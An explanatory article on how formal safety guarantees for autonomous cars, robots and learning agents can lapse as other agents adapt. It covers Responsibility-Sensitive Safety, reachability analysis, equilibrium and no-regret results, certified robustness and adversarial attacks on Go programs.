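# How long a formal safety guarantee stays valid when other agents keep adapting

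## What does a formal safety guarantee promise?

A formal safety guarantee is a statement, backed by a proof or a statistical certificate, that a system meets a precise requirement as long as certain stated assumptions hold. Engineers use such guarantees for cars, aircraft, robots, medical devices and computer programs, mostly where failures are too rare for testing to find and too harmful to wait for. The proof is about a model, which is a fixed mathematical description of the system, its surroundings and the other agents in them, such as human drivers or other companies' robots. The world changes after the model is written, so a guarantee can stop applying to a real machine even though the proof is still correct.

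### The parts, and the rule that joins them

A guarantee has three parts. The *specification* states precisely what the system must always, or almost always, do or avoid, for instance "never hit the car in front". The *model* defines how the system and everything around it can behave. The *proof* or *certificate* shows that every behaviour the model allows (or all but a small fraction) meets the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees, calls these parts the safety specification, world model and verifier.

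None of this touches a real machine yet. For that one needs *assumptions*, checkable conditions on the system, its surroundings or other agents. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote the link down as a rule for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls a physical process. Let $m$ be the model and $x$ the material the designers used offline, such as training data and calibration logs. Let $w$ be the real machine and $e$ the conditions it meets in operation. All four together make a configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$. Then

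$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G).$$

If the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$, and the assumption $A$ holds for the whole configuration, then the real machine in its real environment satisfies the operational guarantee $G$.

The rule makes it fairly clear why a guarantee can become invalid over time. The model and the data stop changing when the designers finish, so if the first condition is true then, it stays true. The machine and its environment do keep changing, which can make $A$ false. If that happens, the machine may still be safe, by luck or by a margin nobody calculated, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

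Researchers' assumptions are patchy. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on verification, control and runtime assurance (checking a system while it operates). They gave each assumption one or more labels. Of these labels, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how the researchers had simplified the system and how far they trusted the simplification. The environment and other agents accounted for 7.1%. Sensing, perception, the properties of neural networks and human behaviour each accounted for less than 6%. These low shares are odd because safety was the most common guarantee, and a proof about a car's steering does little to protect a pedestrian the car fails to detect. When Li and colleagues rewrote the assumptions as formulas, temporal logic, the usual notation for conditions that unfold over time, made up only 3.0% of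 the formal ingredients.

The human-behaviour figure needs some caution because the survey left out research on how people interact with such systems, and engineers may have recorded assumptions in their files that they left out of a page-limited conference paper. Still, the conditions most likely to change after deployment are among those researchers write down least.

### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

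A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every behaviour in a stated set and involves no probabilities. For example, the file-compression library lean-zip comes with a proof, checked in the language Lean, that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes using an AI agent to attack the library with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, for which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime, the underlying software that every Lean proof assumes is correct. The first bug came from a missing specification and the second from a false assumption, and neither disproved the theorem.

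A *statistical guarantee* holds with a stated probability, provided the data behind it resemble the data met in use. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article on their work, reports that 275 million miles without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the chance of a death on any one mile is $p$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ = 275 million, this is just under 5%, so a fleet with that death rate or a higher one would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

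Li and colleagues recommend that such claims distinguish the failure rate tolerated in use, $\alpha$, from the risk that the collected data were misleading, $\delta$. The full claim is then that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the collection of the data, the system meets its specification in at least a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of its runs. In the driving example, $\alpha$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile and $\delta$ is 0.05. Conformal prediction also gives guarantees of this kind. It uses past prediction errors to construct a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability.

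Past test results are evidence of future safety only if future conditions resemble past ones. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that over about 271 million miles in five areas up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is strong evidence, but applying it to a sixth city, or to 2028, takes a further assumption. Changing the car itself weakens the evidence more. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that after a change to even one line of the planning software, the test miles have to start again from zero, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer proofs.

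### A worked example: the safe following distance

Their alternative, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with proofs attached. The simplest rule concerns two cars in one lane. The rear car must keep far enough back that, if the front car suddenly brakes, it can stop in time. The minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{max,accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2 a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

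where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, the delay before it starts to brake;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most the rear car can accelerate during that delay;
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest the front car will brake;
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

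The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, where it is still speeding up when the front car brakes and then brakes as weakly as the rule permits. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 m at its original speed during the delay, plus 0.4 m from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 57.8 m to stop, for a total of 68.2 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is the difference, about 43 m.

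Comparing stopping distances is enough here because the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once the two cars have equal speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either the one at the start or the one at the end. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that this reasoning fails when the rear car has the better brakes, because the cars can overlap during the manoeuvre even if their final positions don't. They gave a corrected formula for that case, which doesn't arise with the numbers here.

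Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then extend the result from one braking event to a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond as above, and an induction over successive dangerous moments shows that it never hits the car in front. The argument has no time limit, so within the model the guarantee lasts forever. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a separate formal verification of RSS, also proves same-direction safety.

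*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, describes their central trick as reducing future safety to a condition that a car can check now, and adds that this is impossible without assumptions about how other vehicles behave. The rear car continually measures the gap and the speeds, but it cannot measure the front car's maximum braking, so someone has to choose a value for it.

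Suppose, then, that front cars come to brake at up to 10 m/s². The table keeps everything else in the example as it was.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 34.8 m |
| 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| no limit | 68.2 m |

A car still keeping 43 m is now 5 m short. If the rest of the worst case also came true, it would hit the stationary front car at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). The theorem is still true for front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less, but it no longer covers every car on the road. The rear car could avoid this crash by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, which most cars can easily do on a dry road. But its safety is no longer guaranteed, and nothing in its ordinary driving would show that.

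The scenario is plausible. Koopman and colleagues point out that better brakes, different tyres and even a driver's leg strength can raise a car's braking ability. Most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), they add, but some on public roads probably do. Assuming no limit would mean keeping 68 m, as if every car ahead were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that as incompatible with normal traffic and want regulators to set reasonable values. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 goes some way towards this with a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move. But Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) note in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that it does not guarantee that conforming cars are safe with one another.

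People disagree about how much a theorem with such conditions is worth. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* cites RSS as evidence that provable safety can work in messy physical settings. One commenter called this a misrepresentation, citing slippery roads and pedestrians who have never heard of the rules. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a system would have to quantify perfectly what it does not know. He also suggested the words "modulo assumptions", which the post's author then added to the title, and proposed measuring progress by how far the assumptions shrink. That seems right, though shrinking them involves a trade-off. Here, dropping the assumption about the front car's brakes requires an extra 25 m of road per car.

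### What can change, and who is doing the changing

Three kinds of change can undo a guarantee like this one, and each can enter the formula at a different place.

Other agents adapt. Drivers brake harder, follow closer or merge into smaller gaps than they did when somebody chose the parameters.

Updates can change the system itself. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues mention that one over-the-air update can change two million vehicles overnight. If new software lengthened the response time in the example from 0.5 s to 0.7 s, the safe gap would grow from 43 m to about 51 m, a larger increase than the one caused by the front cars' better brakes.

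Driving conditions change as tyres wear and roads freeze. Koopman and colleagues computed the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s. The gap is 40.5 m if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g. It grows to 695.3 m if the rear car's braking falls to between 0.05 g and 0.1 g, as it might on ice.

Adapting agents are the hardest of these to handle, and it matters whether they react or learn. An agent that *reacts* follows a fixed rule, so its action depends only on the situation. Its action is $a = \pi(s)$, where $s$ is the situation and $\pi$ is the rule. An agent that *learns* changes the rule. Its action is $a = \pi(s, z)$, where $z$ is a strategy that shifts with experience, so it can respond to the same situation differently in March and in June.

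In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) programmed a simulated autonomous car to slow human drivers down, for example by merging in front of them, assuming that people would respond to the same move the same way every time. Forty-five people online and ten at a steering wheel each met this car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's moves worked at first, but drivers adapted. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often (except at the roundabout, where few had ever yielded), and those at the wheel drove farther. Better driving skill is an unlikely explanation for the second group, who had practised beforehand until they reached expert-level scores. The study shows that a response that looks dependable can fade within a few dozen encounters, but it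 is weak evidence of how fast real drivers change, because the car was unusually antagonistic and participants lost only points in a collision.

Field data are harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymo car and 9.57 m for human-driven ones, and the difference persisted when the researchers matched speeds. A safety margin based on human traffic would therefore not fit the gaps an autonomous car encounters. It is less clear that the Waymo car faces more danger, because gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of it. The comparison also cannot show whether drivers have learned to exploit a cautious car or are applying an old habit to a vehicle that brakes smoothly. Answering that would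 require records of the same traffic over years, as autonomous cars become more common, and the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that no such dataset exists at scale.

Whether an agent counts as reacting or learning also depends on the model. If the rule by which $z$ changes is known and fixed, the model can include it, and the learning agent then counts as a reacting agent with a longer memory. Difficulties arise when the rule is unknown or also changes.

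The *validity period* of a guarantee is the time, or the number of changes, for which its assumptions can be shown to hold. Suppose a car keeps the 48.2 m gap on a road where nobody yet brakes harder than 8 m/s². If someone could show that the hardest braking on that road rises by at most 0.1 m/s² a year, and that nothing else in the formula gets worse, the validity period would be twenty years. Without such a bound, the assumption might still hold for twenty years, but the validity period would be much shorter, possibly zero, because nobody could show that it would hold that long.

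## Which guarantees hold however the other agents adapt?

The following-distance rule assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake. Within that limit, the driver may brake at any moment, for any reason and after any amount of practice, so the rule doesn't depend on predicting what other drivers will learn. The same is true of all worst-case guarantees, because the proof covers every behaviour in a stated set and an agent that learns can only move between those behaviours. The idea comes from game theory, where the smallest interesting case has two choices on each side.

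### The maximin strategy

Suppose that each night a guard can watch one of two storerooms and a thief can try to rob one of them. The owner restocks every day, so goods worth 4,000 dollars are at risk each night. The table gives the value of the goods left in the morning, in thousands of dollars.

| | Thief tries East | Thief tries West |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches East | 4 | 1 |
| Guard watches West | 2 | 3 |

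The game is zero-sum because the thief gains whatever the guard loses. A guard who always watches the same room should choose West, which leaves at least 2. A guard who chooses at random can guarantee a higher average. If the guard watches East with probability $p$, the expected value left is $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$ when the thief tries East, and $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$ when the thief tries West. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $p = 1/4$, where both are 2.5. Game theorists call watching East with probability $1/4$ the guard's *maximin strategy* and 2.5 the *value* of the game. The guard cannot guarantee more, because a thief who picks a room by tossing a fair coin holds any guard to 2.5 on average.

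A thief who learns tries East on night $t$ with some probability $q_t$, which can depend on every earlier night and on any amount of analysis. The expected value left is $2.5\,q_t + 2.5\,(1-q_t) = 2.5$ whatever $q_t$ is, so the expected average over any number of nights is also 2.5. Bad luck can still push the actual average lower, but the chance that it falls below 2.4 over 1,000 nights is under 1%. This follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on sums of such random amounts.

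The guarantee holds only if the thief cannot predict the guard's draw, which on a computer usually requires cryptography. If the thief could predict it, the guard would get 1 on East nights and 2 on West nights, an average of 1.75, and would do better to watch West every night. The payoffs must also stay the same, and the thief must not find a way to rob both rooms at once.

Even when all this holds, keeping the guarantee means giving up chances to do better. Against a thief who tries East every night out of habit, a guard who noticed could keep 4 instead of 2.5, but would be left with 1 on the night the thief changed rooms.

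### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A guarantee about an average is enough for a storeroom, but a car must avoid a collision on every trip, so engineers need a version of the same idea that holds for every run. One such method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it uses. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between two players, in which one tries to steer the system away from a set of unsafe states and the other tries to steer it into them.

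A robot flees along a straight corridor from a pursuer, which catches it by coming within 1 m. The robot can run at up to 3 m/s and the pursuer at up to 5 m/s, so the pursuer can close the gap by 2 m every second. Over ten seconds, it can force a capture from any gap of 21 m or less. If the gap is larger, the robot can avoid capture for the full ten seconds, whatever the pursuer does.

For less obvious cases, let $x$ be the state of the whole system, $a$ the robot's action and $b$ the pursuer's, with $a$ and $b$ limited to fixed sets $A$ and $B$. The laws of motion are $\dot{x} = f(x, a, b)$. Choose a function $g$ that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. In the corridor, $g$ is the gap minus 1 m. Then score each run by its worst moment, the lowest value $g$ takes. The robot maximises this score and the pursuer minimises it. The *value function* is the score under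 best play on both sides over a period of length $\tau$:

$$V(x, \tau) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \sup_{a(\cdot)}\; \min_{0 \le s \le \tau} g(x(s)).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the pursuer's strategy, a rule that picks its action at each instant from everything the robot has done up to and including that instant. To compute $V$, one starts from $V(x, 0) = g(x)$ and lengthens the period in small steps according to

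$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} = \min\Big\{0,\; \max_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} \nabla V \cdot f(x, a, b)\Big\}.$$

The expression after the comma is the rate at which the value changes when the robot does its best and the pursuer responds in the way that is worst for the robot. Because of the minimum with zero, a run that enters the unsafe set and then leaves it still counts as a failure. In the corridor, $V = x - 1 - 2\tau$, where $x$ is the gap in metres. With $\tau = 10$, the value is zero at a gap of 21 m, as before.

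*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that if $V$ is positive, the controller can keep the system a strictly positive distance from the unsafe set throughout. If $V$ is zero or negative, the opponent can force a failure. The action $a$ that achieves the maximum in the equation gives a safe controller, so the same calculation shows where safety is possible and how to achieve it.

All of this still holds if the pursuer learns. Whatever algorithm it runs, and however many earlier chases it has trained on, in this chase it maps what has happened so far to an action from $B$, so it is one of the strategies $\gamma$ already included in the formula's worst case. The pursuer in the formula also has a slight advantage over real opponents, because it can react to the robot's current action with no delay.

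The classic two-dimensional pursuit game has two identical cars that drive at a constant speed and can turn only so fast. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, described the game with three numbers, the pursuer's two position coordinates and its heading, all relative to the evader. They lengthened the period covered by the guarantee from a few seconds until the unsafe set stopped growing, at which point the guarantee had no time limit. The game already had an exact solution, so they could check their result against about 240,000 known points on the set's boundary. The average error was under 3% of the grid spacing.

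They then applied the game to air traffic. For each pair of aircraft they ran it twice, swapping the roles, and counted a failure whenever the two came within five nautical miles of each other. On roughly 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. It raised so few even though it assumes that pilots chase each other, which they do not. Aircraft at high altitude turn slowly and have a lot of room, so I would not expect the same result on a crowded street.

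Mitchell and colleagues point out that the numerical solution can err in either direction, so a state just outside the computed unsafe set may be unsafe. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six, and six variables are too few to describe one car and two pedestrians.

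A guarantee lasts indefinitely only if its proof is correct. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that published theorems for deriving the safe set from the value function had left out two conditions. In one counterexample, the faulty theorem marks a state as unsafe although the controller can escape from it. In the other, it marks a state as one from which the controller can reach a target, although the opponent can prevent this. Both errors occur where the value is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about them immediately.

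### Robust invariant sets

Guarantees with no time limit usually rest on an *invariant set*, a set of safe states that the system never has to leave. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call a set control-invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside forever. Checking this directly would require following the system forever from every state. A theorem by Mitio Nagumo reduces the problem to a check at the set's boundary, because a system that moves continuously must cross the boundary to leave.

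Suppose a smooth function $h$ is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, with a slope that does not vanish there. Adding an opponent makes the set *robustly* invariant, and the condition becomes

$$\max_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, a, b) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } h(x) = 0.$$

At every boundary state, the system therefore has an action that keeps it from leaving the set, whatever the opponent does. If the robot in the corridor could also run at 5 m/s, the worst rate of change of the gap would be $5 - 5 = 0$, so the set of gaps of at least 2 m would pass the test and the robot could stay ahead indefinitely.

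If the pursuer later gets a better motor and reaches 5.1 m/s, the rate becomes $-0.1$ and no gap is safe forever. A robot that starts 21 m ahead is still safe for 200 seconds, because the pursuer has to make up 20 m at 0.1 m/s. A small breach of the assumption can therefore turn an unlimited guarantee into a useful time-limited one, provided that someone knows the size of the breach.

Invariant sets are practical because an ordinary controller can run the system most of the time. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the safe controller takes over only when the value is close to zero. Many shields, the runtime components that block or replace unsafe actions, work this way. The caution instead makes the safe set smaller. Wang and colleagues computed a safe set for a model car on a race track and found that it shrank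 inwards from the edges of the track as the speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

### Less caution: Deception Game

Worst-case methods treat opponents as more changeable than they are. Mitchell and colleagues observe that these methods let an uncertain quantity jump to any value in its set at any instant, which can be far too pessimistic if the quantity is constant or changes slowly. For example, a driver whose habits shift over months is treated as if those habits could change several times a second.

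*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced this pessimism for a simulated car approaching someone who is crossing the road on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction only. Guarding against both possibilities for the whole manoeuvre makes the car hang back, but planning only for the likelier one will sometimes cause a collision. Neither approach accounts for the information the car will soon gain by observing the person's movement.

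So they put the car's own learning into the game. The state becomes $z = (x, b)$, where $x$ is the physical state and $b(\theta)$ is now the probability that the car gives to each type $\theta$ of person. The rule by which the car updates $b$ joins the laws of motion. The set of actions open to the opponent then depends on what the car believes:

$$\hat{U}(z) = \bigcup_{\theta \,:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon} U_\theta(x).$$

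$U_\theta(x)$ contains the movements possible for type $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. The person may make any movement possible for at least one type to which the car assigns probability $\epsilon$ or more. If an unlikely type becomes likely again, its movements return to the set, and the calculation allows for that in advance. Solving the game over $z$ instead of $x$ gives a set of starting states from which the car can reach its goal without a failure (a collision or leaving the road), whatever the person does within $\hat{U}(z)$.

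This includes opponents who try to mislead the car. In one run, the person alternated between walking and Segway movements to hide whether they were on foot or on a Segway. The car turned left, which provoked a movement that only a pedestrian could make, and then passed safely in front of the person.

Hu and colleagues compared four policies in a simplified version with five variables, which they could solve on a grid. They ran 1,000 random trials of each policy, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.2. In a second test, the opponent broke the assumption by choosing movements from types that the car gave a probability as low as 0.05.

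| Policy | Failures, assumption holds | Failures, assumption broken | Mean time to finish, assumption holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Drops types below the threshold, without planning for later changes of belief | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| *Deception Game* | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

The method in *Deception Game* was as safe as full caution and about 25% faster when its assumption held, but only full caution still prevented every failure when the assumption was wrong.

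A larger version with 18 variables was too big to solve on a grid, so *Deception Game* approximated the solution with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, and lost the theoretical guarantee. Against an opponent trained to cause failures, the resulting policy failed in 5.7% of trials when the opponent kept to the assumption and in 36.4% when it did not. Against a person who was just walking a little erratically towards a goal, it failed in 0.5%. The policy that guarded against every type now failed too, in 5.2% to 22.3% of trials depending on the opponent, and ran out of time in most of the others.

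*Deception Game* suggests choosing $\epsilon$ by testing the car's inference on a large dataset. The worst-case guarantee then depends on a statistical assumption that the inference will work as well on people in future as it did on the people in the data. If pedestrians learn new ways of crossing in front of autonomous cars, this assumption can fail even while every physical limit in the model still holds. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero removes the dependence and restores full caution.

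A safety filter can also start from an approximate model and become more conservative as it detects local mismatches between the model and reality. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) built such a filter in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* and used it to let a small wheeled robot learn in the real world with little human help.

### Guarantees that assume an equilibrium

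Other agents usually have goals of their own, and few of them want a crash. *Rational verification* uses this. It asks whether a property holds when the agents are in *equilibrium*, where no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. In symbols, a set of strategies $\sigma$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \le u_i(\sigma) + \varepsilon$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i'$, where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all the others. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, work on the related problem of finding such strategies, and give the motive plainly: allowing for all behaviour, including irrational behaviour, tends to produce overly conservative solutions.

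Agents that are still learning are not yet in equilibrium. For example, two robots might meet in a corridor many times a day. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both keep left, but only 1 if both keep right, because the right side is slower. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide and each get 0. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and neither leads to collisions.

Now suppose the two robots collide at their first meeting, and each then makes the best reply to what the other did last time. The robot that kept left switches to the right and the one that kept right switches to the left, so they collide again. They keep colliding for as long as they use this rule. The proof that equilibrium play avoids collisions is correct, but it doesn't apply here because the robots aren't playing an equilibrium.

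In a third equilibrium, each robot keeps left with probability 1/3, and the two collide in 4/9 of their meetings. A verifier would therefore have to specify whether the property holds in every equilibrium or only in some.

Adalat and colleagues recognise that the game keeps changing from each agent's point of view while the others update their strategies. Their method freezes the learned strategies, uses fresh runs to estimate how often each agent achieves its goal, and searches for ways one agent could gain by changing its strategy. The result is a *snapshot guarantee*, computed for the agents' behaviour at one time. If the search finds little to gain, the agents have little reason to change their strategies. But the search is approximate, and an agent can change for other reasons, such as a software update that alters its goals.

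### Guarantees about agents that keep learning

Some results in game theory apply while the agents are still learning. They make the mild assumption that the agents are *no-regret* learners, which *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) defines in terms of *regret*. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff it would have received by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the others do.

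An agent can easily achieve this with a standard formula called multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions that would have done well and lowers the probability of the others. With $N$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent's expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. For two actions and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 18.6, or less than 0.02 a round.

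The colliding robots have high regret. A robot that had always kept left would have received 2 in every other meeting, for an average of 1 instead of 0. A no-regret learner would therefore not stay in that loop, but no-regret learners can still collide. In the third equilibrium neither robot has any regret on average, and by a theorem that Loftin and colleagues use, some pair of no-regret learners converges to it.

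What no-regret learning can do, in some games, is limit how bad things get in total. Tim Roughgarden proved this in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2009). Let $C_i(s)$ be the cost to player $i$ when the players' choices are $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the total. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-*smooth*, with $\mu < 1$, if for any two sets of choices $s$ and $s^*$

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

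On the left, each player in turn switches alone from $s$ to their part of $s^*$, and the formula adds up what they would pay. Let $s^*$ be the choices with the lowest total cost. If $s$ is an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so $C(s)$ is no greater than the left-hand side. Hence $C(s) \le \lambda C(s^*) + \mu C(s)$, and rearranging gives

$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to show that no player gains by switching to $s_i^*$. No-regret learners have the same property on average, apart from their regret $R_i$, which here counts extra cost. Summing over the rounds gives

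$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s^t) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*) + \frac{1}{(1-\mu)\,T}\sum_i R_i.$$

The last term shrinks as the players go on learning. They never have to settle down, and they can all use different algorithms.

The best-known application is to affine congestion games, in which drivers choose routes and the delay on each stretch of road is $ax + b$ when $x$ cars use it. Suppose $y$ drivers use a stretch under $s^*$ and $z$ use it under $s$. A driver who switches to it alone finds at most $z + 1$ cars there, counting their own. For whole numbers, $y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2$, and summing this over all stretches shows that the game is smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$. The ratio $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ is then 5/2, so in the long run no-regret drivers together spend at most 2.5 times as long on the road as they would under the best possible plan.

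The bound cannot be lower. *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias, 2005) gives an example with three players and six resources. The players can be pictured as drivers and the resources as stretches of road, where the delay in minutes equals the number of cars. Each driver has a direct route of two stretches and a detour of three. If all three go direct, they share no stretches and take $3 \times 2 = 6$ minutes in total. If all three take their detours, each has one stretch alone and shares two with one other car, which takes $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$ minutes, or 15 in total. A driver who switched back to the direct route alone would meet two other cars on one stretch and one on the other, and would also need 5 minutes. So no driver has any regret, and all three can keep taking the detours, which add nine minutes a day to their combined travel time.

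Roughgarden's argument requires the same players throughout. Thodoris Lykouris, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos relaxed this requirement in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (2016), where each player has some probability of leaving in each round and being replaced by an arbitrary newcomer. The best plan changes as players are replaced, so the players need low *adaptive* regret, which is measured against a benchmark that can also change. The proof compares the players with a nearly optimal plan that changes slowly. Such plans exist in many classes of games, and the total outcome then stays close to the bound for a fixed population, even with frequent turnover.

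These results about learning agents are strong, but they bound delay averaged over drivers and days, not accidents. A city could meet the 5/2 bound even with a crash at the same junction every morning. Counting each crash as an enormous delay would not help much, since delay would then no longer rise linearly with traffic and the 5/2 bound would not apply. Guaranteeing a specification such as "never hit the car in front" still requires defining a set of behaviours for the other agents and checking the worst case among them.

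### Behaviour outside the set

A worst-case guarantee is silent about anything outside its set. Image recognition has a particularly clear example, because there the set has a measured size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described a widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It adds random noise to an image many times and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label appears with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$, then no change to the image smaller than

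$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An attacker may learn for years and still cannot change the label by staying within the *certified radius* $R$.

The radius is small, however. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes of size up to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Brightening the whole image by one level exceeds that radius, and so does a raindrop on the lens.

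Other tasks, such as the board game Go, have no obvious radius to certify, and in Go an excellent record has proved to be far from a guarantee. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well by ordinary standards. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could carry it out unaided.

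*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three kinds of defence. For one of them, KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. A new attacker, trained with 6% as much computing power as the defender, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56% against a stronger version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions for each move.

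The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender beat all attackers from earlier rounds, mostly losing only a few games in a hundred. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The defence had some effect, since the attacker needed considerably more training to win when the defender searched more deeply. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues used a different type of neural network, but the new program was vulnerable to the same class of attack.

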